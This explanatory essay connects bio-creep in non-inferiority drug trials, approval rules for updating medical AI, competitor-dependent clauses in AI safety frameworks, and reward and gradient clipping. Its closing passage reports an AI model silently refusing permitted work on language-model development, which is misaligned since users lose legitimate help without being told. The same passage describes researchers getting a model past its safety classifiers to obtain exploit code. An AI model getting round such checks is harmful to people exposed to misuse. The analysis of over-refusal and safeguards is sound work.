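Like the Soviet planners, regulators who approve new products have to choose what to compare a new result with. When doctors already have a drug that prevents death or serious harm, it is usually unethical to give trial patients a placebo instead, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one. The new drug doesn't have to be more effective, since it may be safer, cheaper or easier to take. A non-inferiority trial checks only that it isn't worse than the existing drug by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

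If the new drug then becomes the comparator in the next trial, the drug after it may be slightly worse again. Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. The margin caps how far quality can fall at one approval, but not how far it can fall over many.

### Ten passes in a row

Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points in cure rate, and every new drug cures 1 point fewer patients than the last one approved. Each drug passes, because a loss of 1 point is within the margin. If the original drug cured 80 percent of patients, the tenth successor cures 70 percent. If 70 percent would have recovered on a placebo, the tenth successor works no better than the placebo, and none of the ten trials would reveal this because none included a placebo group.

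With a fixed reference, researchers compare every new drug with the original. If the original cures 80 percent of patients, the drugs that cure 79 and 78 percent pass and the one that cures 77 percent fails, so the total loss is limited to 2 points.

Real trials measure cure rates only roughly, so a small observed loss isn't enough to pass. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Union's medicines regulator, explains the usual rule. Researchers calculate a 95 percent confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference in cure rates, and the new drug passes if no value in it is a loss as large as the margin. Under this rule, a drug that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5 percent chance of passing.

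Suppose the random error of a trial in the example is typically half a point. The observed difference must be better than about −1.02 points, so a drug that is 1 point worse than its comparator passes 52 percent of the time. If the comparator is always the most recently approved drug, each new drug that is 1 point worse has that same chance, and about 19 trials produce ten approvals and a total loss of 10 points. If the comparator is always the original drug, a candidate that is 2 points worse passes 2.5 percent of the time, and one that is 3 points worse passes about 4 times in 100,000. The chances are the same under conditions closer to common practice, with a margin of 10 points, losses of 5 points per drug and about 500 patients in each group.

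A non-inferiority trial is easier to pass when it is badly run. If patients skip their pills or switch to the other drug, the two groups become more alike. This may cause a good drug to fail a trial that has to prove it better, but in a non-inferiority trial it hides a worse drug's shortfall and may let that drug pass. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 percent of participants cross over to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent.

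### Tying the margin to a placebo

Regulators try to stop bio-creep by deriving the margin from older trials that compared the existing drug with a placebo. In EMA's example, those trials show that the existing drug beats a placebo by somewhere between 10 and 16 points, so the cautious assumption is 10. With a margin of 4, a new drug that passes should keep at least 6 of those 10 points, or 60 percent of the benefit.

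A margin set as a share of the benefit shrinks as the benefit shrinks. If three drugs in a row each kept only 60 percent of the previous one's benefit, the benefit would fall from 10 points to 6, then 3.6, then about 2.2. Further drugs at the same rate would never bring it to zero, but after the first three, patients would already have lost almost four fifths of it.

This protection also depends on the existing drug still working as well as it did in the old trials, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. Suppose the existing drug once beat a placebo by 10 points but now beats it by only 4, because the germs have become resistant or the patients are different. With a margin of 5, a new drug could pass despite being 4.5 points worse than the existing one, which would make it 0.5 points worse than a placebo. The EMA therefore asks for a stricter margin when researchers expect the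 assumption to fail.

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated chains of trials to see which of these problems matter most. Each chain began with a placebo-controlled trial in which the true rate of the disease event was 1.5 times as high in the placebo group as in the treated group. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, and each new drug had to keep at least half of its comparator's benefit. The comparator was normally the approved drug with the highest estimated benefit, so it changed only when a newly approved drug looked better.

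When each drug's effect stayed constant, bio-creep was rare. Even with the weakest pool of new drugs and the smallest trials, only 6 percent of the chains led to an ineffective drug (one with a rate ratio of 1.1 or less) being approved. With better pools, the figure was usually below 1 percent. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried choosing the comparator that would make it easiest for a useless drug to pass, but the results hardly changed.

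The results were worse when the share of patients who could benefit from this kind of drug fell steadily from 95 to 45 percent over the chain. An ineffective drug was then approved in up to 16 percent of the chains, and a harmful one in up to 5 percent. Larger trials helped much less than before, because they reduce random error but can't correct an outdated estimate of how well the comparator works.

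The chains that went wrong also tended to start with a lucky first trial. In one setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined, the first trial's estimate of the rate ratio averaged about 1.9 in chains where an ineffective drug was later approved and about 1.7 in the others, while the true value was about 1.5. A fixed reference is therefore only as accurate as the measurement that established it. The worst results came when analysts treated the comparator's estimated benefit as exact, with ineffective drugs approved in as many as 48 percent of the chains.

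### How often it has happened

The US Congress asked its audit office, the GAO, to look for bio-creep in practice. The GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) covers 175 applications for new kinds of drug that companies submitted to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2002 and 2009. Forty-three included non-inferiority trials, and the FDA approved 18 mainly on that evidence. Twelve of the 18 were for infections. Most margins were between 5 and 20 percentage points, and 10 was the most common.

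GAO found no evidence of bio-creep. One likely reason is that the comparator seldom changed. FDA officials said that after they approved a drug on the basis of a non-inferiority trial, later trials would most likely use the old comparator again, unless the new drug had proved superior. In one case, FDA reviewers noted that the drug they were approving would be unsuitable as a future comparator.

The finding is reassuring about the FDA's procedures but is weaker evidence about the drugs. GAO explains that without placebo groups, nobody can tell how close a drug's effectiveness has come to that of a placebo. A long chain was also unlikely to form in this sample, because no condition accounted for more than three of the 18 drugs.

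GAO also describes a weakness that the FDA had already started to correct. Before 2007 the agency had approved drugs for sinus infections, ear infections and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis based on non-inferiority trials. These conditions often clear up without treatment, so nobody could be sure how much the comparator had helped, and a new drug could match it even if neither had any effect. In 2007 and 2008 the FDA warned companies that such trials might not be able to show that a drug for these conditions works.

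Another way to look for bio-creep is to check whether new drugs in non-inferiority trials are worse than their comparators on average. In *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) collected results from 63 completed trials in a public register, which reduces the risk of counting only successful trials. They concluded that a general decline was not imminent, because the new treatments were slightly better on average.

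The average matters because an approval test by itself raises quality. It blocks large losses and lets every gain through. If half of the new drugs are 3 points better than their comparators and half are 3 points worse, a test with a margin of 2 points approves only the better ones. Quality declines only if the proposals tend to be losses small enough to pass.

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, tested how well the margins of 174 real trials would protect against degradation. They assumed that 69 percent of the treatments entering such trials were truly worse than their comparators, and simulated each trial 10,000 times with its own margin and number of patients. In the median trial, a treatment that passed still had a 56 percent chance of being worse. When they assumed that half of the treatments were worse, the average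 share of worse treatments among those that passed was 36 percent.

The 56 percent figure comes from a stress test and is not an estimate of how many approved treatments are worse. Gladstone and Vach acknowledge that the evidence favours the milder assumption, since two reviews of actual trials found an average difference near zero. But an average over all of medicine could hide a decline in one field. They calculated the lowest risk for cancer research, at 40 percent, and the highest for psychiatry and diabetes, at 63 percent.

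A margin of 10 percentage points can also allow a large increase in treatment failures. In the trials that counted successes and failures, the existing treatment worked for 82 percent of patients on average. A new treatment that works for 72 percent fails 28 patients in 100 instead of 18, an increase of more than half.

The risk is greatest when the kind of change being proposed tends to reduce quality. For example, researchers who want to shorten a course of antibiotics may test a shorter course against the standard one and, if it passes, test an even shorter course against that. Each new course is likely to be a little less effective than the last. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids these successive comparisons by testing all the durations in the same trial.

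*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* warns about stents and heart valves that manufacturers test only against the previous generation. Some of these trials had wide margins even though the new device had no clear advantage to justify a loss. Even when manufacturers claim an advantage, patients may not get it. Engineers designed dissolving stents to shorten the time patients need blood-thinning drugs and to reduce late clots, but in later studies some of the expected benefits were absent or the results were worse than with ordinary stents.

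*Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* proposes a permanent network of hospitals that would test every new antibiotic against the same high-quality comparator. This fixed reference works as long as the comparator remains effective. If bacteria become resistant to it, a new drug could pass by matching a treatment that no longer helps.

### A rule for updating medical AI

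A software company can release a new version every month, while a drug company may take years to bring out a successor to a drug. The FDA traditionally approved only "locked" medical algorithms, which don't change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers describe planned changes in advance and then release them without separate reviews. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked what rule should be used to approve or reject updates automatically.

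They judged each version of a disease-detection program by its sensitivity, the share of ill people it correctly flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 0.05 and at least one rises. The rule allows some loss because a useful change often improves one measure while slightly lowering the other.

A series of acceptable updates can end in a version that nobody would accept. Suppose the original version has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80. The first update lowers sensitivity by 0.025, to 0.775, and raises specificity by 0.0125, to 0.8125. The second raises sensitivity by 0.0125 and lowers specificity by 0.025, so both end at 0.7875. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but the final version is worse than the original on both measures.

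Feng and colleagues used exactly these steps in their first simulation, in which every proposal lost half a margin on one measure and gained a quarter on the other. A real manufacturer could produce a similar series without bad intentions, for example by making its program cheaper or simpler. They compared six approval policies:

| Policy | What it compares an update with | Final sensitivity when proposals slowly got worse | Average sensitivity when proposals rose and fell |
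|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing; it never approves an update | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Blind | Nothing; it approves every update | No better than chance | 0.762 |
| Baseline | The original version | 0.779 | 0.766 |
| Reset | The last approved version | 0.715 | 0.791 |
| BAC | Every approved version | 0.778 | 0.787 |
| BABR | Every approved version, with a budget that can grow | 0.777 | 0.787 |

Reset, which uses a moving reference, approved about nine updates on average over 200 time steps, and both measures fell from about 0.79 to about 0.72. Baseline, which uses a fixed reference, approved only about one, because a version worse than the original on both measures can't pass.

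### Testing against every earlier version

BAC stands for "bad approval count". An approval is bad if the update is unacceptable compared with at least one previously approved version, so the policy tests each proposal against all of them. Apart from errors in the tests, this keeps each measure within 0.05 of the best level any approved version has reached. Like the planning targets, the reference can rise but never fall. But each comparison uses new patient data for both versions, so a lucky result doesn't permanently raise the standard as a lucky year raised a factory's target.

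Running so many tests would normally produce more errors. BAC limits them by comparing a proposal with the oldest approved version first and moving on to newer ones only as long as it passes. A bad update can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should have failed. The chance of that is at most the error rate of a single test, however many comparisons would follow.

Errors also add up across proposals, so BAC sets a budget for the expected number of bad approvals. In the simulations, this was 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. An even split gives each proposal an error rate of about 0.0125, a quarter of the 0.05 that Reset allows. As old tests drop out of the window, their share of the budget becomes available again. With an unlimited window, the budget would eventually run out and the policy could approve almost nothing.

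BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", lets the manufacturer earn a larger risk budget. Each time a version proves superior to the previous benchmark, it becomes the new benchmark and the policy allows more risk on later proposals. Feng and colleagues tied the budget to benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could easily inflate its approvals by alternating between two versions that are acceptable compared with each other.

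### What a fixed reference costs

In the next simulation, the proposals got better for the first 15 time steps, then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten steps. This is more realistic, since few manufacturers would submit only bad updates. Reset now had the highest average performance of all six policies, and Baseline had the lowest of the four that run any tests.

Baseline failed because early improvements made its reference too easy to beat. Suppose a program starts with both measures at 0.70 and improves to 0.80. An update that lowers both to 0.72 still beats the original, so Baseline approves it. Reset rejects it because both measures fall 0.08 below the current version. Over the whole simulation, Baseline approved about 42 updates and Reset fewer than three. Baseline performed almost as badly as Blind, which approved everything.

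A fixed reference protects the starting level but not any gains made since. A moving reference protects most of the latest gains at each step but allows small losses to accumulate. BAC guards against both problems and came close to the best policy in both simulations.

BAC's stricter tests delay improvements when most updates are good. In a simulation where each proposal raised both measures by 4 points over the last approved version, all the policies that approve updates ended at about 0.80, but some took longer. Average sensitivity over the period was 0.790 under Blind, 0.771 under Reset and 0.753 under BAC. If the program detects strokes, the hospital would miss some patients during the delay whom a better version would have caught.

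BAC also failed when conditions kept changing. Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times, as could happen if the mix of patients changed with the seasons. BAC approved some of them during a favourable period. Sensitivity under BAC ended at 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the original version without updates. The drug trials had the same weakness, because a comparison became misleading once the conditions behind it had changed.

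These results show that a series of approvals that each look sensible can lower both measures. They don't show how often real medical software gets worse, because they come from simulations, some of which Feng and colleagues designed specifically to make the policies fail. Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approval with a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, because no automatic policy can limit errors forever without also blocking many good updates.

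They also mention a commercial reason to keep changing a product. Competitors find it hard to prove that their product is better than a version that has already been replaced. A moving reference can therefore protect a company from comparison with its rivals as well as with its own past performance.

### Which version counts under US law

Congress wrote advance approval of changes to medical devices into law in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The device must be safe and effective even without those changes.

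Many devices reach the US market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. Under the 2022 law, only the version the FDA cleared or approved can be a predicate, not a version the manufacturer later changed under its plan. If a program gets slightly worse with each automatic update, a competitor can't use the weakened version as its predicate.

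This rule fixes the reference within one product but not across products. Once the FDA has cleared a competitor's device, that device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so a chain of slightly weaker devices remains possible, although the FDA must now decide on each one. The law also doesn't prescribe one comparator for all updates within a plan, so protection within a plan depends on the tests the manufacturer proposes and the FDA accepts.

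### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish frameworks describing which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. The safeguards required by some of these frameworks have depended partly on what other companies do.

OpenAI included such a clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic reserved a similar option in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic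 said that if it lowered its requirements in this way, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

Both companies gave much the same reason. If people can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on one more model prevent little additional harm but still place the full burden on the company and its ordinary users. This argument is sound for a single decision.

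The objection is that each release is compared with a world that earlier releases have already made more dangerous. Suppose companies treat a 2 percent increase in total risk as too small to matter, and each release adds 1 percent to the existing risk. Every release passes, but ten of them raise the total by more than 10 percent. This is bio-creep with risk in place of cure rates, and a test that measures only the latest addition will not detect it.

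OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's limits the decline. Two companies that follow this rule cannot undercut each other, but both can weaken their safeguards each time a third company without the rule does, as long as they stay slightly above it. The least careful developer with a sufficiently capable model then determines how far the others may lower their safeguards. A fixed minimum for each level of capability would prevent this, but the more careful companies would have to keep paying for safeguards that users could avoid by switching to a rival.

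## Even clips on uneven rewards and gradients, 2013 to 2026

As in the gambler's case, a limit with equal bounds can still cut more on one side if the inputs are uneven. Machine-learning researchers apply such limits to rewards and gradients.

### One range for every game

In 2013 DeepMind presented DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. DQN predicts the total reward that will follow each action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. It learns by correcting these predictions, and large rewards lead to large corrections. A goal in Pong is worth one point, while an event in another game can bring thousands, so a step size that suits one game may be far too large or too small for another. As *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, DQN clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that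 one step size works well across all the games.

Atari scores are whole numbers, so clipping turns each reward into −1, 0 or 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost earns at least 100. After clipping, both earn 1, so DQN would prefer a path with two pellets to a path with one ghost.

When every reward is larger than 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it scores instead of how much, according to *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In many games, scoring more often also earns more points, and clipping then makes learning easier and does little harm. Clipping distorts the agent's goal much more in a game with small, frequent penalties and large, rare rewards.

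### Why agents stood still in Pitfall

In Pitfall the player explores 255 rooms that contain only 32 treasures. Each treasure is worth between 2,000 and 5,000 points, while hitting an obstacle can cost as little as 1 point. Take a route with ten 1-point penalties and one treasure worth 4,000:

| Reward the agent learns from | Ten penalties | One treasure | Whole route | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
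| Game score | −10 | 4,000 | 3,990 | 0 |
| Clipped to [−1, 1] | −10 | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 0.001 | −0.01 | 4 | 3.99 | 0 |

Clipping reduces the treasure from 4,000 points to 1 but leaves each penalty at 1 point. In the real game, the route would be worth taking even with 3,999 penalties. After clipping, one penalty makes it no better than standing still, and two make it worse.

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start. DQN averaged −286 points and most later agents scored zero or slightly less, while an average human scored 6,464.

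Clipping can't be the whole explanation, though, because Pop-Art, an agent that learned from unclipped rewards, still scored −3. An agent that never reaches a treasure receives only penalties, so standing still is the best policy it has found, however the rewards are scaled.

Go-Explore gets around this by searching before it trains. It keeps an archive of promising situations, returns to one of them, and tries random actions from there. Once it has found good routes, it trains a neural network to follow them reliably when the game varies a little. For Pitfall, the search also needed the player's position and room number.

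The search finds the treasures, but the network still has to learn that they outweigh the penalties along the way. Ecoffet and colleagues found that clipping made this nearly impossible because penalties were so common and treasures so rare. They instead multiplied every reward by 0.001, which kept the rewards in proportion and made them small enough for most of the usual training settings to work. The trained networks averaged 59,494 points, compared with 47,821 for a human expert. For other games, Ecoffet and colleagues kept the clip because it lets many games share the same settings.

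Ecoffet and colleagues also had to change a rule that worked only when all rewards were positive. To save time, the training procedure stopped any attempt whose score was lower than the demonstration's score 50 steps earlier. Suppose the demonstration loses a point at step 20 and an attempt copies it perfectly. At step 50, the procedure compares the attempt's score of −1 with the demonstration's score of 0 at step 0, and stops the attempt. They solved this by allowing a deficit of 250 points.

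### A clip that favours rewards

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, describe an agent that learned 30 different tasks in a three-dimensional world. Its reward rule was uneven on purpose:

$$f(r) = 0.3\,\min(\tanh r,\,0) + 5\,\max(\tanh r,\,0).$$

The function tanh is a smooth clip that keeps values between −1 and 1. The formula then multiplies positive results by 5 and negative ones by 0.3, so a gain counts almost 17 times as much as an equal loss. Since tanh 1 is about 0.76, a reward of +1 becomes 3.81 and a penalty of −1 becomes −0.23. Rewards can't exceed 5 and penalties can't go below −0.3, however large the original values are.

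The likely purpose was to encourage exploration, since an agent loses little by trying something risky if penalties are small. In the Pitfall example, the ten penalties would total −2.28 and the treasure would add 5, so the route would score higher than standing still.

The rule also encourages bad gambles. Suppose an action wins 1 point 10 percent of the time and otherwise loses 1. It loses 0.8 points on average, but its average transformed reward is +0.18. An agent trained this way would accept the gamble whenever the chance of winning exceeded 5.7 percent, rather than 50 percent. This bias may be useful in a simulation that the agent can restart, but it would be dangerous in a robot that can break.

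### What replaced reward clipping

Pop-Art adjusts its scale to the rewards. It keeps a running mean and spread of the learning targets, subtracts the mean from each target and divides by the spread. Whenever these statistics change, it also adjusts the last layer of the network so that the predictions stay the same when converted back to the original scale.

Suppose the mean is 0 and the spread is 100, so an output of 0.5 stands for 50 points. The agent then finds a treasure, and the mean rises to 200 and the spread to 1,000. Without an adjustment, the same output would stand for 700 points. Pop-Art changes the output to −0.15, which still stands for 50 points.

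Shifting and scaling all the targets together leaves the order of the actions unchanged, so a treasure still outweighs thousands of penalties. In tests on 57 Atari games, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* found that replacing the clip with Pop-Art left overall performance about the same. Some games got worse, because learning from the true rewards is a different and sometimes harder problem.

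Removing the clip without replacing it can reduce an agent's score to almost nothing. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) compares agents that each learned all 57 games at once. Scores are on a scale where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is human performance. The median score of an ordinary IMPALA agent was about 60 percent with clipping and close to zero without it. With Pop-Art added, the median was 110 percent with clipping and 101 percent without. So in the typical game, clipping did no harm to the Pop-Art agent and may have helped slightly. But a median over 57 games would hardly change if the agent failed completely at a few games like Pitfall.

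Another approach compresses large values smoothly. A typical function, close to a square root, turns a total gain of z points into √(z + 1) − 1 and a total loss of z points into the negative of that. A logarithm compresses large values even more. The agent compresses its estimate of the total instead of each reward, so the Pitfall route, with a compressed value of about 62, remains far better than standing still.

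Compression still causes some bias when results are random. In the gambler's fair game, a win of 9 becomes 2.16 and a loss of 1 becomes −0.41. The average is −0.16, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.34 points. This error is smaller than the loss of 0.8 after clipping to the range from −1 to 1.

In tests for *Observe and Look Further* (2018), an agent using compression did significantly better than the same agent using Pop-Art. The comparison may have put Pop-Art at a disadvantage, because the training data contained highly rewarding situations from the start, before Pop-Art's statistics had time to adapt. By 2021 compression was nevertheless the dominant method for unclipped Atari rewards, and Agent57, the leading agent at the time, used it.

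Clipping remained competitive. *Return-based Scaling* (2021), which proposes another way to normalize rewards, reports that clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than the alternatives in one comparison. The choice of method matters less for language models trained on questions with a right answer, where the reward is often 0 or 1, so clipping to [−1, 1] would change nothing.

### Clipping the length of a correction

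A neural network's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable parameter, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Norm clipping, which is separate from the clipping of probability ratios in language-model training, limits the gradient's length:

$$\text{clip}_c(g) = g\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\|g\|}\right).$$

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and c is the threshold. The gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so with a threshold of 1 it becomes (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but is a fifth as long.

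Engineers use norm clipping because a single huge gradient can ruin a network that has trained well for days. Clipping also helps protect privacy, because if a training procedure clips the gradient from each person's data and then adds random noise, no one person's data can change the model much.

If every gradient came from all of the data, clipping would only slow training down. Clipped gradients would still point in the right direction, and near the best solution gradients would become shorter than c and no longer be clipped. But training normally uses small random batches, whose gradients can be long even at the best solution, where they cancel only on average.

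*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* gives an example with one parameter, x, and three data values, −3, −3 and 9. The aim is to minimize the average squared distance to the values, so the best x is their mean, 1. The gradient for each value is x minus that value, so at the best point the gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which add up to zero. Clipping at 1 changes them to 1, 1 and −1, which average 1/3, so training moves x down, away from the best point.

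It stops at −2.5, where the three gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and −11.5. Clipping changes the last to −1, so the sum is zero again. With a threshold of 4 it stops at −1, and with a threshold of 8 it stops at 1, the mean of the data, because no gradient there is large enough to be clipped. With a very small threshold it stops close to −3, the median. Lowering the threshold therefore moves the result from the mean toward the median, which is good if the 9 is a typing error but bad if it is a real measurement.

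### Why symmetric noise is mostly harmless

Noise is symmetric if every random error is as likely as its opposite. Suppose the true gradient is 1, the noise is +3 or −3 with equal probability, and the threshold is 3. The two possible readings are 4 and −2. Clipping reduces the 4 to 3 and leaves the −2 unchanged, so the average correction is 0.5, which is half as strong as it should be but has the right sign.

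*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* proves that this works in any number of dimensions. Let ∇f be the true gradient, ξ the noise and g the clipped gradient. If ∇f is no longer than three quarters of the threshold, then

$$E\langle \nabla f,\, g\rangle \ \ge\ \|\nabla f\|^2\; P\left(\|\xi\| < \tfrac{c}{4}\right).$$

The left-hand side measures how well the clipped gradient aligns with the true one on average, and it is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. The bound follows from pairing each error with its opposite. The sum of the two clipped gradients in a pair never points against the true gradient. If the noise is shorter than c/4, each noisy gradient is no longer than 3c/4 + c/4 = c, so clipping does not change either one and both contribute in full.

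The guarantee doesn't help if the noise is never that small. Suppose the only data values are −3 and 3, and the threshold is 1. When x is between −2 and 2, the clipped gradients are +1 and −1. They cancel, so nothing pulls x toward the best value, 0. The same thing happened to the follower whose equal speed limits were too tight for it to recover from its starting position.

Even when the resting point is right, clipping can make the result less precise. For bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1, clipping at 1 reduces the variance of the noise to 0.52 but weakens the pull toward the best solution to 68 percent of its strength. Suvorikova and colleagues derive a formula for the variance of the average position over a long run, which divides the first number by the square of the second. This gives 1.11, or 11 percent more variance than without clipping. They prove that every finite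 threshold increases the variance when the noise is bell-shaped. Clipping helps with some heavy-tailed noise, and in one standard example a very low threshold reduces the variance from 3 to about 1.85.

The evidence that real gradients tend to be symmetric comes from private training on two datasets. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* examines random two-dimensional projections of the gradients. The gradients were asymmetric at the start of training but soon looked symmetric. This is encouraging, but random projections of high-dimensional data tend to look bell-shaped anyway, so the method could miss a skew confined to a few directions.

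When a model already classifies most examples correctly, the gradients for those examples may scatter evenly around zero while the rest scatter evenly around some other average. The combined distribution is lopsided, but the average gradient still points in the right direction after clipping.

### Skewed noise and the point where training settles

When noise is skewed, clipping generally moves the resting point. Clipping at 2 moved it from zero to 0.78 in the bowl from Suvorikova and colleagues, with the gambler's numbers as noise. The same calculation works for any threshold λ between 1 and 9.

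Near the resting point, the rare reading x + 9 becomes λ, while the common reading x − 1 is within the bounds. The average reading is then

$$0.1\,\lambda + 0.9\,(x-1),$$

which is zero at x = 1 − λ/9.

The resting point x is 0.44 with a threshold of 5, 0.11 with a threshold of 8, and zero with a threshold of 9. The extra error is x²/2, so it falls faster than x. As the threshold rises from 2 to 5 to 8, the error drops from 0.30 to 0.10 to 0.006.

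The noise in this example never exceeds 9, so a high enough threshold removes the bias completely. In practice people rarely know how large the noise can get. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* therefore assumes only that its standard deviation is at most σ, and asks how close to the best solution training must get. A gradient of zero would mean that it has arrived. With small enough steps and a long enough run, the remaining gradient is at most of the order of

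$$\min\left\{\sigma,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{c}\right\}.$$

A rough argument explains the second term. Noise with standard deviation σ exceeds c on at most a fraction σ²/c² of steps. If the clip removes about c each time, the average loss is at most about σ²/c² times c, or σ²/c.

The paper also proves that this can't be improved in general. For any threshold up to 2σ, there is a problem on which the clipped method can settle only where the remaining gradient is at least σ/12. For any larger threshold c, there is a problem where the remaining gradient is at least σ²/(6c). The proof uses noise with two outcomes, much like the gambler's, and makes the rare outcome rarer and larger as the threshold rises. For σ = 1 and c = 5, the two outcomes are 10 apart and the rare one has a probability of about 1 percent, which leaves a gradient of 0.05. For c = 10, they are 20 apart, the probability is about 0.25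 percent, and the gradient is 0.025. Doubling the threshold halves the worst-case gradient, but no finite threshold eliminates it for every dataset with the same σ.

These are worst cases, and a particular dataset may do much better. But the effect also appears in ordinary experiments. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* tests clipping on a simple bowl-shaped function with skewed noise and on a standard classification dataset. Smaller steps brought training closer to the best solution only without clipping, because with clipping they reduce the random scatter around the resting point but don't move the point itself.

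### When the error shrinks

In these examples the gradient acts as a restoring force. Clipping weakens it but usually leaves enough to stop the movement, so the parameters settle at a shifted point instead of drifting. Reward clipping has a similar effect. The Pitfall agent settles on standing still, which is the best policy for the clipped rewards, and more training only reinforces it. The main exception is a direction in which the error hardly changes, where the gradient may be too small for the parameters to settle before the run ends.

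How quickly the bias shrinks as the clipping threshold rises depends on how often very large gradients occur. If only the gradients' variance is known to be finite, doubling the threshold halves the bound on the bias. If the average of their fourth power is also finite, doubling the threshold reduces the bound of Suvorikova and colleagues to an eighth of its previous value.

They also calculate how fast the threshold should grow with the length of the run to make the bias negligible compared with the random error. If the average fourth power of the noise is finite, the threshold can grow like the cube root of the number of steps, so a run 1,000 times as long would use a threshold ten times as high. Their proof assumes that the algorithm can clip the noise without changing the true gradient, which real algorithms can't do because they only receive the sum of the two.

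A clipping threshold that adapts to the data may still leave a bias. Some methods set the threshold at a quantile, such as the 90th percentile of recent gradient lengths. If the gradients become shorter, the threshold falls with them, and about one in ten is still clipped. Shulgin (2026) proves in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* that a bias remains at any fixed quantile, and that changing the quantile and the step size on a suitable schedule removes it.

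Averaging more samples helps if it happens before clipping. In the example with the values −3, −3 and 9, single gradients at the best point have a standard deviation of 5.7. Averages of 100 random draws have a standard deviation of 0.57, so a threshold of 1 clips fewer than one batch in ten. These averages are also distributed nearly symmetrically, so clipping removes about as much on one side as on the other.

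Private training can't use this remedy, because its guarantee depends on limiting each person's contribution before averaging. A larger batch reduces the random error but leaves the bias unchanged. In the example, clipping each gradient at 1 gives an average of 1/3 at the best point, at any batch size.

*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* proposes adding random noise to each gradient before clipping it. Large noise smooths the clip's sharp cutoff, so a gradient of −8 again counts for almost twice as much as a gradient of 4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, the resting point in the example moves from −2.5 to about 0.95, close to the correct value of 1. But the pull toward that point is about 17 times weaker, so training needs far more samples to reach it. This noise doesn't protect privacy by itself, so the usual noise after clipping is still necessary.

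The bias can also affect some groups of people more than others. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* cites experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which underrepresented classes had longer gradients, so clipping removed more of their influence. The value 9 loses influence in the same way. Without clipping, the model ends up 4 away from each of the two majority values and 8 away from the 9. With a threshold of 1, it ends up 0.5 away from the majority and 11.5 away from the 9.

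## Safety filters and training that see only one kind of error, 2022 to 2026

While gradient clipping becomes lopsided when the data are lopsided, a safety filter can become lopsided because people report one kind of mistake and not the other. If a chatbot helps someone break into a computer, newspapers and governments may hear about it. If it refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal, most users reword the question or go elsewhere, and the company may never find out.

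In June 2026 a single report led Anthropic to make a filter stricter. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block whatever they rate as dangerous. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

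Losing a request this way is a small inconvenience for each programmer, and few would report it. Users do complain, but only when they know a request was refused. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologized for "the wrong tradeoff" over a restriction on developing advanced language models, which Fable 5 had applied without telling the user. The company promised to make the restriction visible and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined its classifiers.

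### How small rules add up

Suppose every incident leads a company to add a rule that also blocks 0.5 percent of harmless requests, and the company never withdraws one. If the rules make their mistakes independently, a harmless request gets past all n of them with probability 0.995ⁿ, so the share blocked is

$$1-0.995^{\,n}.$$

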